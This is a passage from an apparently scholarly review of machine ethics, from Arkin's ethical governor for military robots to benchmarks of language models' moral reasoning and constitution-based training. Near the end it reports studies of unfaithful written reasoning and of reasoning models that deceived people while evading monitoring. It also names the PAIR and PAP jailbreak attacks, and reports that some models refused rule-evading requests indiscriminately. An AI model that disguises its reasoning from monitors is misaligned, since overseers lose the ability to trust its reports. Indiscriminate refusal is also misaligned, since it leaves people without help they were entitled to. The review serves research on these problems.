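The third check requires an obligation, an order to fire, even when nothing forbids the shot. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, call these obligations "the sole justification for the use of lethal force" inside the robot. In the team's simulations, one obligation was to engage enemy convoys. That shows that somebody wanted convoys destroyed, but the commander would have to supply a normative reason for destroying any particular one.

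The team tested the design on a simulation of a real incident from 2006, when the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The robot had an obligation to attack the group, but a prohibition blocked the shot because the target was near a cultural landmark, the cemetery. The legal text behind this prohibition forbids attacks on cultural property, while the robot's formula covers any target close to it, so somebody had to decide what distance counted as close. The funeral didn't affect the robot's decision, and this prohibition wouldn't have protected the mourners if they had met in an open field, although many people would think the funeral mattered more than the location.

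In the prototype, the proportionality check uses a table with five levels of military importance and four levels of collateral damage, and 13 of the 20 combinations permit the attack. In one simulation, an enemy convoy was surrounded by a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a way to bomb the convoy that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and the table permitted that much damage for a target of that importance. The team described the table's values as purely hypothetical, which is reasonable for a prototype. But if a real weapon used such a table, a dead passenger's family would want someone to justify that entry, and the governor could only report the entry, not justify it.

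Arkin and colleagues also assumed that robots would learn to tell combatants from civilians reliably, but acknowledged that they could not yet do so in most situations. Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the US Department of Defense intended to use the system.

### Signing for the mission

Since people are supposed to provide the justification, the design includes a "responsibility advisor" that requires them to accept responsibility explicitly. Before a mission, the operator reads and accepts each obligation to use force, one at a time. She then reads any prohibitions that have changed since her training and types her name to take responsibility.

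Two people, ideally the operator and her immediate superior, must separately authorize firing against the governor's verdict. The screen lists each prohibition that firing would violate, with an explanation and any relevant opinions from ethicists, and the operator ticks off the prohibitions one by one. The system then logs the override and notifies lawyers in the US military and international authorities. One person can call off a shot that the governor has allowed, with no explanation required.

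The log therefore records who set aside which prohibition. But the design doesn't require either person to record their reasons, which a reviewer would most want to know. Adding a box for them would be easy. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser to leave out the override altogether, so that the robot can only err by not firing.

They explain why responsibility belongs with people by comparing the robot to a soldier who follows orders. By their account, the Nuremberg trials accepted orders as an excuse only if the soldier believed that the act was legally and morally permissible and that he had no other morally reasonable option. A robot can easily meet both conditions because its makers determine what it "believes", so responsibility returns to the people who designed, deployed and commanded it.

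In the only test reported in 2009, an experimenter played an inexperienced user on two missions. The program displayed the right obligations and prohibitions both times. The team was still trying to find out whether operators who see those screens will follow the laws of war more closely, and this test doesn't show that they will.

### What a proof covers

In their 2018 survey, Dennis and Fisher propose a more general design, in which several separate reasoners each assess the available actions for one ethical feature, such as safety or privacy, and an "ethical arbiter" uses their reports to decide between the actions. Assessing different features requires different methods. A robot can use a simulation to predict whether it will bump into a patient, but probably not to determine whether telling his daughter about his illness would invade his privacy.

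Dennis and Fisher had not built the arbiter, and they say the design doesn't solve any of these problems by itself. Its main attraction is that engineers could formally verify the arbiter separately from the reasoners that feed it.

Model checking is a method of formal verification in which a program checks that a property *φ* holds in every possible run of a model *M* of the system, written *M* ⊨ *φ*. Dennis and Fisher were part of a team that applied it to an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. The aircraft's policy ranks harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to itself and damage to property. It may have up to four places to land: an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. That gives 15 combinations with at least one place available. The team checked them all and confirmed, for example, that the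 aircraft lands on the road only if the empty field is unavailable.

This proof is much better evidence than a few successful test flights. But if the engineers had ranked property above people, they could have used the same method to prove that the aircraft would always land on people rather than power lines. The proof also covers only the model, in which a field is empty if the program has labelled it empty, so if the camera misses a hiker, the aircraft may land on her and the proof would still hold.

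Dennis and Fisher draw the first of these distinctions themselves in their 2024 paper. They had proved that a robot following Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics endangered itself only when every alternative would harm a person or disobey an order. They point out that this did not establish that the people affected would want Asimov's priorities.

They also describe a partial remedy, which is to check the rules against situations where people already know the right answer. For the smart home that refused to evacuate, they tried to verify that it would evacuate in any fire, by day or night. This check can reveal a bad rule because it doesn't depend on the rule being correct. It can't help with real dilemmas, where people don't agree on what the machine should do.

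A proof therefore fulfils only part of the duty that Dennis and Fisher assign to developers and deployers, which is to make sure that the machine's reasoning is ethical. It is an unusually strong form of tracing, but somebody still has to defend the ranking to support the verdict.

### Using the same arguments to decide and to explain

The governor can report which prohibition stopped a shot, but a robot often lacks information about which facts hold. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) discusses a hospital robot that receives calls from patients with no information about how urgent they are. It has to choose between answering a call and recharging its battery.

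The robot makes an argument for each possible situation and each principle that applies to it. Each argument's strength is the probability of the situation times the importance of the principle. The robot adds up the strengths for each option, adds the option's expected usefulness for the robot's ordinary work, and picks the option with the highest total.

Suppose a patient either needs resuscitation or wants water, and the robot's battery is too low to fetch water and get back to the charger. In this invented example, the principle of answering urgent calls has an importance of 100 and that of recharging has an importance of 5. The usefulness is 1 for answering and 4 for recharging.

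| Chance of resuscitation | Answer the call | Recharge | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 × 100 + 1 = 11 | 0.90 × 5 + 4 = 8.5 | answers |
| 2% | 0.02 × 100 + 1 = 3 | 0.98 × 5 + 4 = 8.9 | recharges |

The robot stores these arguments as a graph and gives the same graph as its explanation. The arguments it gives are therefore the ones that produced the verdict, which matters for basing. If we delete the argument about resuscitation from the first row, the total for answering falls to 1 and the robot recharges. Baum and colleagues contrast this with building a graph afterwards for a system whose workings nobody can inspect, where the arguments might be rationalizations that played no part in the decision.

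The drawback is that engineers can no longer prove much about the robot's behavior. Baum and colleagues introduced moral principles partly because people wouldn't trust a robot that abandoned a dying patient to save its battery for later emergencies. But they acknowledge that their robot might not attempt a rescue if the chance that anyone needs one is small enough, as in the second row. They would want stricter guarantees for autonomous weapons.

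They conclude that the robot's behavior, though perhaps not verifiably ethical, is always "justifiable". That is true only if the principles and the numbers are justified. They assume that people have already chosen the principles well. The explanation may also be hard to use when many facts are unknown, and Baum and colleagues leave open how to extract a useful explanation from a large graph.

### Cases nobody foresaw

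Dennis and Fisher explain that engineers want machines with explicit ethical reasoning because it is increasingly difficult to work out at design time what would be ethical in every situation a machine may face. This is a problem for leaving the justification to the builders, who may have no reason to give for what the machine does in a situation nobody thought about.

The builders may still have a justification, because a reason can cover cases that its author never imagined. Someone who forbids attacks on hospitals in order to protect the sick also has a reason to spare a hospital that opened yesterday. The problem arises when a rule applies but the reason for it no longer settles the matter. Suppose enemy soldiers start shelling a village from the cemetery. The governor would still block a shot at them, although the people who wrote the prohibition may never have considered whether respect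 for a cemetery should outweigh the villagers' lives.

One reply is to restrict where the machine works. Arkin's robot may attack only certain kinds of target, in areas that people have approved in advance, and it holds its fire when no obligation applies. This makes sense for a weapon because doing nothing is usually the safer mistake, although it may not be safer for the villagers. Such restrictions don't help an aircraft that has lost its engine, since the aircraft has to land somewhere.

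Another way to limit the damage is to choose tasks where mistakes do little harm. Dennis and Fisher describe a later governor that monitors conversations between caregivers and people with Parkinson's disease, who often lose control of their facial muscles and so can't show what they feel. If it detects a sign of trouble, such as raised voices, it can respond with a remark or a gesture. If it gets this wrong, the people in the room can usually ignore it.

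### Who has to answer?

The governor's design gives responsibility to the people who write the rules of engagement, those who translate them into code, the commander and the operator. After a wrongful death, each could blame someone else. Robert Sparrow argued in 2006 that fully autonomous weapons are unethical because someone must be responsible for a war crime, and it would be unjust to blame the commander. Andreas Matthias had raised a related worry in 2004 about machines that learn, since their operators can't predict what they will do.

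Arkin and colleagues reply to Matthias by keeping neural networks and similar methods out of the ethical components. Only one component adapts, and it can change only the explicit constraints. It never does so during a mission, and the operator learns of any changes before the next mission. They reply to Sparrow that people can accept responsibility openly in advance, though they admit it would be naive to expect this to solve every problem.

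Their replies make it easier to find somebody to hold responsible, which matters a lot. But being liable for a decision is different from being able to justify it. An operator who has typed her name can face a court martial over the people in the taxi without knowing why the table permitted their deaths. Arkin and colleagues require the developer who adds a constraint to take responsibility for its ethical appropriateness. If the developer also had to record the reasons for each constraint and each table entry, somebody could at least answer the family's question.

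### Why automate moral decisions?

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer has asked why we should automate moral decisions instead of leaving them to people. Speith (2024) collects arguments on both sides in *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability*. Machines might help people make better moral decisions, much as calculators help them with arithmetic, and programmers who have to state values explicitly may notice biases they would otherwise have built in. But machines that correct people's moral mistakes might encourage incompetence, and building one society's values into them could impose those values on others.

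Speith's main reply to the critics is that companies and governments will deploy more and more machines anyway, and a machine that behaves slightly better is preferable to one that doesn't. This is a good argument for adding a governor to a robot that will be used regardless, but a poor one for deploying the robot at all, especially if people allow it because it has a governor.

Arkin's more specific argument for military robots is that they don't need to protect themselves. Soldiers who kill civilians often plead self-defense, but a robot's makers can program it to risk destruction rather than shoot someone who may be a civilian. A human soldier could hardly be expected to do the same every time. An army might not accept losing that many expensive robots, however.

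The case for automation is strongest when a decision can't wait. If an uncrewed aircraft loses its engine and its radio link, nobody can choose a landing place for it, so people have to settle beforehand what it should avoid hitting. But a doctor usually has time to talk to a patient who refuses an antibiotic. If a program decided instead, the patient would lose the chance to change the doctor's mind.

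## Language models: moral reasoning or its imitation

A patient who disagrees with a language model can argue with it and get counterarguments. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text, and then train further to give useful answers. It can discuss a refused antibiotic, a drowning stranger or a case that nobody has written about. But nobody can look inside it and find a table, a rule or a weight for informed refusals, because its billions of weights, unlike METHAD's nodes, don't each stand for something a person can name.

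Most of the older programs met the demand for tracing more easily than any other, but language models largely fail it. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, argues that the older criteria for artificial moral agents assumed a transparent design, and proposes ten functional criteria instead, such as sensitivity to context. These may help someone choose between models, but a model could be very sensitive to context and still give arguments that had nothing to do with its verdicts.

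A language model can't work like Block's lookup machine, because its weights couldn't store even a tiny fraction of the possible conversations. It has to generalize from its training text. Researchers disagree about whether it has learned to respond to moral reasons or mostly to the way people word them.

### Delphi

In 2021, Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and colleagues presented Delphi, a language model that gave short verdicts on everyday situations. It was trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments, according to *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026). Delphi could therefore predict what people would say about a situation, which isn't the same as working out what is right. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compares such systems to one that perfectly predicts people's answers to math questions and so would copy their mistakes, such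 as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

A model that learns from a crowd's verdicts may also average them. If 55% of people think a cashier should report a friend who steals from the till, the model learns "report him", and its verdict doesn't reflect the other 45%. Several of the researchers who built Delphi later worked on such problems. In 2023 they published ClarifyDelphi, which asks questions about a situation, and Value Kaleidoscope, a project about conflicting values. According to Nokhiz and colleagues, Value Kaleidoscope showed that systems trained to average people's preferences erase real differences in values.

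Good scores on early tests also proved misleading. In 2022, Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman examined language models that had outscored people on an ethics dataset. The models made basic moral errors that people rarely make, and the team could reverse the models' verdicts by rewording a case without changing anything morally important. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar write in *Beyond Verdicts* that evaluations still focus mainly on whether models match human judgments.

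### Performance and competence

In February 2026, Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues published a plan in *Nature* for testing models more thoroughly. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of May's university, their main distinction is between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, and moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. This distinction is close to the one between support and basing.

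Haas and colleagues think current tests can't establish competence because of what they call the facsimile problem. A model's answer may read like moral reasoning even though the process that produced it was nothing like moral reasoning. People who rate finished answers, as in a moral Turing test, can't tell whether moral reasoning produced them.

Their remedy is to design tests that a model imitating moral reasoning would probably fail. Because the standard dilemmas and commentary on them are already in models' training data, the test cases should be new. They should also mislead any model that tailors its answers to what the questioner seems to want. In one example, artificial insemination creates a very unusual family. A model that relied on resemblance to familiar cases might object to incest, although the case raises different issues.

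Testers should also repeat each case in different formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. They should vary both relevant and irrelevant facts. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if the lie protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference.

A moral table would pass that last test for any case in its domain, so the new cases matter most. Haas and colleagues also point out that acceptable answers vary between cultures, a problem that better-designed questions can't solve. May doesn't believe current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

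### Finding what matters in a case

Kilov and colleagues had already tried to test more than language models' verdicts. They divided moral competence into five tasks: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighting them, saying why they matter, combining the reasons into a judgment, and noticing what further information would help.

Their first experiment used 12 short cases from earlier research and six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. The team also collected answers from 22 non-philosophers and kept the best one for each case. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs.

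The team turned these choices into a score *β* for each system and fixed the score for the human answers at 0. The chance that people prefer system *i* to system *j* is 1/(1 + e^−(*βᵢ* − *βⱼ*)). GPT-4o scored 0.33 on identifying relevant features, so people would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any of the five tasks.

Published cases make the first task easy, however, because they leave out most irrelevant facts and use verbs like "steal" that make the relevant ones obvious. The second experiment used 12 unpublished cases that avoided loaded language and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 0.14 to −0.35, which means its chance of being preferred to the human answer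 dropped from about 53% to 41%. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 still did about as well as people.

This matters for basing, because a system can hardly base its verdict on a fact it hasn't picked out. But the two experiments also used different cases, human answers and judges, so the irrelevant details may not explain the whole drop. The second experiment also included professional philosophers, who did no better than anyone else. Perhaps philosophers aren't better at this, or the judges couldn't recognize a better answer.

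A newer test avoids the first problem. Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes 1,000 generated cases that his group gave to models both in a clean version and with distracting material added. This time the models picked out much the same features in both versions, while the added material completely disrupted the answers of a very small model with half a billion weights. Lazar, who also co-authored the 2025 experiments, concludes that the problem looks almost solved for written cases, but he doesn't give the scores and allows that the test may be too easy. The test also measures agreement between two answers, so a model that overlooked the same important fact both times would do well.

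### The thousand dilemmas of MoReBench

In October 2025, Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, including Choi from the Delphi team, published MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas. Philosophers wrote criteria for what a good analysis of each dilemma should include. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) say in *MoReBench* that they wanted to find out whether models' decisions reflect coherent moral reasoning or only "surface-level compliance". Another model checked each analysis against the criteria, and even the best models met only about 60% to 75% of them, weighted by importance.

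This result may not be bad, because the 500 public dilemmas have about 23 criteria each and nobody had measured how many of them a person's analysis would meet. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, therefore had models write the criteria themselves, as the philosophers had done. The table compares how much of the philosophers' lists each model covered in its ordinary analyses and in its own lists, for a sample of 100 dilemmas.

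| Model | Ordinary analysis | List of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |

The models can evidently produce many relevant considerations that they leave out when they simply discuss a case. A good analysis should leave some things out, so a modest score needn't mean poor reasoning. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, produced a better list than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deciding which considerations settle a case may be harder for models than listing them, which seems to be easy.

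Zhu and Lazar also found that the models' lists contained 2.26 times as many unique points as the philosophers'. Many of these were general advice about reasoning, such as connecting the argument to the conclusion or suggesting practical steps. But the models had 1,448 points labelled as consequences, duties and rights, or role obligations, close to the philosophers' 1,330.

Finally, they argued that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific. Under MoReBench's instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include, but some combined several demands or required a particular way of making a point. After GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 44% of the criteria to be more general, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

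More general criteria are easier to meet, so some increase in scores was almost inevitable. With the rewritten criteria, the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0%, just behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.2%. It seems more likely that the revised test can't distinguish the two models than that such a small model reasons about ethics nearly as well as a leading one.

This exchange is mostly about support. Zhu and Lazar make a good case that models can state the reasons an expert would look for, at least in tidy written dilemmas. They acknowledge that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons.

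### Can a model rank moral wrongs?

An agent that weighs wrongs against each other should be able to rank them. If it judges wounding a bystander worse than betraying an ally, and betraying an ally worse than damaging a temple, it should judge wounding the bystander worse than damaging the temple. This property is called transitivity. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models for it between January and April 2026: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast.

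They wrote short descriptions of seven kinds of wrong, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, and had the models choose the worse one in each of the 21 possible pairs. They used six sets of descriptions and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of answers in all. They read each model's probability of choosing "1" or "2" before it had written anything.

In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the model's more likely choice in every pair. Only eight sets passed a stricter test, which required that choice to have a probability of at least 90% in every pair, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. Wasson and colleagues describe the orderings as mostly weak or unstable, but 36 out of 60 is far better than chance. Random choices would pass the easier test about once in 416 tries, because only 5,040 of the 2²¹ possible patterns of choices among seven wrongs fit a ranking.

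The order of presentation is a more serious problem. Reversing it changed the ranking, or the places where no ranking fit, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some of these changes may have been small, since two neighbors swapping places would count, but others were large. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs, but as the second least serious when each pair was reversed. People's moral judgments also shift with presentation order, but people don't regard that order as a reason for a verdict.

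The team also showed how averaging can hide the disorder. In this invented example, each figure is the chance that a model judges the first wrong in a pair to be the worse one.

| | Wounding or betrayal | Betrayal or temple damage | Wounding or temple damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Second set | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Each set of comparisons is circular. In the first, wounding is worse than betrayal, betrayal is worse than damaging the temple, and damaging the temple is worse than wounding. The second set runs in the opposite direction. Yet the averages give a consistent ranking with wounding at the top. Similarly, in the real data, four of the five models had a sensible average ranking, with physical harm first and disloyalty last, that matched none of their individual sets.

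Transitivity is necessary for weighing values but doesn't prove it, since a table can be transitive without weighing anything. The models also had no chance to reason before answering, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make their choices more orderly.

Lazar reports a related test in which a statement came in seven versions, each with slightly more of the feature that made it good or bad. A coherent model should prefer the statement to a fixed alternative more often as a good feature increases. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, compared with 10% for a version of GLM 4.5 that had completed only the first stage of training. Lazar suspects that models are more coherent about topics close to their later training, but his group hasn't tested this yet.

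### The same case in different words

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine models on decisions they might face at work. In one scenario, a model monitoring a factory detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to enter a code that will stop the leak, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. In another, a confused elderly customer might be persuaded to buy a more expensive plan. In the third, a bank's customer asks what happens to his data, and the model has been told to send him a link.

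The team wrote each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of severity, and ran each combination 100 times. Without assuming that either choice was right, they tested whether the wording changed the decision, whether the decision moved steadily in one direction as the stakes rose, and whether the model chose consistently or more or less at random. They also added versions in which everyone concerned wanted the same thing, to see whether the model would do what they wanted.

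Rewording a scenario while keeping the same facts and figures changed how often a model took the action by up to 99 percentage points, from almost never to almost always. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one scenario.

The models did respond to the stakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the more expensive plan in 96% of runs when the extra cost was trivial, and in 2% when it would take half the customer's pension. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario, as the stakes rose, the decision either moved in a consistent direction or stayed the same. The models were therefore sensitive to both a morally relevant fact and irrelevant wording. For basing, this suggests that the relevant facts are only part of what produces the verdict.

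Stability isn't always a good sign, either. Several models got nearly perfect scores in the chemical leak case because they did what the engineer asked regardless of the stakes, and gave way when the extra information settled the matter. A well-filled table would get a perfect score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite problem in the bank case, where it insisted on giving the customer details even after the legal team had warned that the documents contained errors and the customer had said he would rather read the policy online.

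Nokhiz and colleagues tested whether language models contradict themselves when applying a single moral theory, such as utilitarianism. They posed three variations of the same problem and translated the models' answers into logical formulas. In the worst case, 78% of the comparisons showed a contradiction, while other cases showed hardly any. They tested only small models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B), so the result is weak evidence about larger ones. The three variations also raised slightly different moral tensions, which might justify some differences between the answers.

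### Answering critical questions

Language models are well suited to the demand to answer challenges, since they can reply to any objection. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) tested how good the replies are by giving the same nine models 200 dilemmas with no clearly preferable answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then identified the kind of argument each model had used and asked the critical questions that apply to it. For an argument from analogy, for instance, the question would be whether the two cases are really alike.

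Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged whether the claims in each defense were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion. A defense failed if it got the lowest mark on any of these. The two judges agreed on whether a defense failed 89.6% of the time, and people decided the cases where they disagreed. This agreement is good but not overwhelming, because only 18.2% of defenses failed, and two judges who each failed that share at random would agree about 70% of the time.

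The next table shows these results alongside the largest change that rewording caused in the workplace scenarios. The middle column is the share of dilemmas in which a model used the same kind of argument in its reasoning before the verdict and in its justification to the user.

| Model | Defenses that failed | Same kind of argument | Largest change from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | unknown | 97 points |
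| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 79.0% | 55 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 78.5% | 75 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 78.5% | 86 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 79.5% | 77 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 77.0% | 88 points |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 12.8% | 66.5% | 46 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 58.0% | 73 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 62.5% | 99 points |

GPT-5.4 defended its verdicts almost perfectly, although it was also one of the judges. In the other study, however, a change of wording could reverse what it did. A model can evidently defend its verdicts well without keeping to them when the wording changes. It might defend "enter the code" or "don't enter the code" equally well, whichever the wording had led it to choose.

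Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed most often, but its failures are hard to interpret. It rarely contradicted itself. When questioned, it usually weakened its original claim and expressed more doubt, which could be evasion or the right response to a good question. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring can't distinguish the two.

They conclude that the models withstood questioning too well to be the kind of imitation that collapses as soon as someone challenges a step. That conclusion is fair, but a more thorough imitation might survive, because training text also contains many good replies to objections. Also, as with a table of stored conversations, a model's concession to one user does not affect its answers to the next unless someone saves the conversation or uses it in training.

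### Does the stated reasoning drive the answer?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to be a way to meet the demand that a verdict be based on the reasons given for it. We could test the bridge robot by deleting its rule about drowning and seeing whether the rescues stopped. Researchers can similarly alter a model's written reasoning and see whether its answer changes.

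Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut language models' written reasoning short, or inserted a mistake into it, and checked whether the final answer changed. How often it changed depended heavily on the task. On most tasks, larger and more capable models relied less on what they had written, perhaps because they could get the answer without it. In the same year, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often for new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it, almost never mentioning the pattern.

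Those models are old, and developers have since trained models specifically to reason before they answer. But Henselmans and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Chua and colleagues of reasoning models trained to behave maliciously. Some of these models openly planned to deceive people, while others wrote innocent-sounding justifications that monitoring didn't catch. Outsiders often can't read the reasoning. GPT-5.4 returns it encrypted, so its middle entry in the table is missing, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro provide only summaries, which may be inaccurate.

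Henselmans and colleagues found that a model's reasoning and its later justification used different kinds of argument in at least a fifth of the dilemmas where they could compare the two. Appeals to consequences were about twice as common in the justifications. For example, a model might decide that you should keep a secret out of loyalty, then tell you that revealing it would ruin the friendship. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all the classifying, so some of the differences may come from inconsistent classification. A person with two good reasons might also mention the one that is easier to explain. Still, anyone who reads only the justification could misunderstand how the model reached its verdict.

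Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. This is compatible with Lazar's finding that clutter hardly affects which features models pick out. A model may list the right facts with and without the emotional details and still change its verdict. If so, those facts can't be the whole basis for the verdict.

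Another of Lazar's studies gave models requests for help in getting around rules, some of them unjust or absurd. A refusal based on good reasons should depend on whether the rule deserves respect and whether breaking it would hurt anyone. Lazar reports that OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whatever the rule, and that Grok helped almost as indiscriminately. Claude and Gemini were better at distinguishing requests to get around unjust or absurd rules from the other requests. This is some evidence that those two base their refusals on such reasons, but it is limited because all the models were too deferential to bad rules.

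Looking inside the network would be more direct. Researchers can already trace some causes of a model's output, mainly in smaller models, but according to Henselmans and colleagues, they can't do this well enough to confirm that a moral verdict rests on the relevant considerations.

### Good arguments and unstable verdicts

Lazar thinks that reasoning well about a single written case is "either solved or solvable", and that the best models probably do it better than the median person. He sees coherence across cases as the next problem. Libert and colleagues are much more pessimistic. They suggest that it may not yet be possible to align systems built on language models with anyone's values, because their verdicts don't come from a stable policy.

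These views are largely compatible, since one is mostly about the quality of arguments and the other about whether verdicts stay consistent. They differ more about what the instability means. Libert and colleagues describe two possibilities. A model may have a policy that wording and chance partly obscure, in which case better training could bring it out. Or it may have no underlying policy and produce only shifting verdicts.

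Lazar raises the possibility that a model's true answer is the one it converges on over many attempts. This would help when a model's answers to the same prompt vary, but not when it almost always acts under one wording and almost never under another, because it would converge on a different answer for each. Averaging over the wordings would produce a single figure, but as with the rankings, that figure might not describe the model's behavior under any of them.

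Lazar also suggests a test that could count against his own optimism. Researchers could give a model real records of AI systems at work in which something morally important happened, and check whether it identifies what mattered unaided. If leading models regularly missed things that human reviewers caught, their success with short written cases would seem to depend on the tidy format. It would count against his optimism just as much if the models listed the right considerations but gave verdicts that didn't follow from them.

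The pessimistic reading would be hard to defend if newer models gave the same verdict however people worded a case, but changed it when the stakes changed. The scenarios would have to be new, because a developer could easily train a model to handle the factory, pensioner and bank cases, and we would learn little from that about how it handles others.

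## Constitutions and model specifications: training on rules or on reasons

A developer can train a language model to handle any particular dilemma, but users will bring it thousands of others. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have published long documents about how their models should behave. Both companies fix some rules in advance and leave other decisions to the model's judgment, but they differ on which decisions to leave to it.

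### Two ways to divide the work

According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude focused on explicit principles and guardrails. The 84-page version of January 21, 2026 mostly explains what Claude should consider when it decides for itself. Anthropic compares Claude to senior professionals, whom we trust to use their judgment instead of a rigid checklist.

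Anthropic accepts that rules make a model more predictable, transparent and testable, but adds that a model may apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated. It therefore reserves its "hard constraints" for especially high stakes. One constraint forbids Claude from giving significant help with a bioweapons attack. Anthropic explains even these constraints, because it wants Claude to "understand and ideally agree with the reasoning behind them". It also puts them above Claude's own ethical judgment. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's main reason for this, which is that its attempt to give Claude good values might fail.

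The October 27 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by who gave them, using a "chain of command". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published on March 25, explains the design. Neither users nor developers can override the hard rules, which mostly prohibit things like contributing to catastrophic risks or physical harm. Everything else is a default. For example, the model normally avoids abusive language, but a user can ask it for a roast. If someone wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one without asking them to justify the business.

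OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. If OpenAI trained them to follow only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for an enormous number of people. It also doesn't think that even a very intelligent model could work everything out from "be helpful and safe". Intelligence can replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success is objective, but it doesn't settle how to weigh one value against another. Models also rarely know a user's full situation, and the public can't debate boundaries unless they are written down.

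This is a good argument for publishing the value judgments, but Anthropic publishes its own too, mostly as reasons. The two approaches also overlap, since OpenAI gives its models lists of considerations to balance in gray areas and doesn't expect rules to cover everything that matters.

### How a written principle gets into a model

In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method called Constitutional AI:

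1. The model answers a request that invites a harmful reply.
2. Given a written principle, it criticizes its answer and rewrites it.
3. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers.
4. The model then compares pairs of answers according to a principle, and its choices provide the rewards for reinforcement learning.

The model learns from answers that fit the principles, but it doesn't have to recall the principles. OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", from December 2024, aims to teach a model to recall its safety policies. Jin, Wu and colleagues reproduced its first stage in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026). In that stage, a model receives a request together with the relevant policies, reasons about them in writing and then answers. Another model discards the poor attempts. The developers train the model on the remaining reasoning and answers but leave the policies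 out of the prompt, so it has to learn to recall them unaided. In OpenAI's version, reinforcement learning follows.

Researchers have since changed where the rules come from. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) derives a guideline from contrasting cases, much as GenEth did. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), a model generates rules about its own behavior, and training can change the rules, the behavior or both until they agree. Rules and behavior also agreed more on principles left out of training. Because either can change, Self-CTRL comes closer to reflective equilibrium than GenEth, which could revise only its principle. However, a model could also become consistent by adopting a bad rule and following it.

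Jin and colleagues asked whether detailed rules are the best basis for a model's reasoning. They trained two small models on 500 examples, using either detailed rules or short rules with illustrative cases. For comparison, they trained the models simply to refuse. The table shows how often two attacks, PAIR and PAP, got each model to comply with a harmful request. In PAIR, another model keeps rewording the request. PAP misrepresents the request's purpose.

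| Training | Llama 3 8B, PAIR | Llama 3 8B, PAP | Deepthought 8B, PAIR | Deepthought 8B, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 44% | 19% | 84% | 49% |
| refusals only | 37% | 9% | 51% | 6% |
| detailed rules | 38% | 15% | 80% | 40% |
| short rules and cases | 30% | 12% | 79% | 31% |

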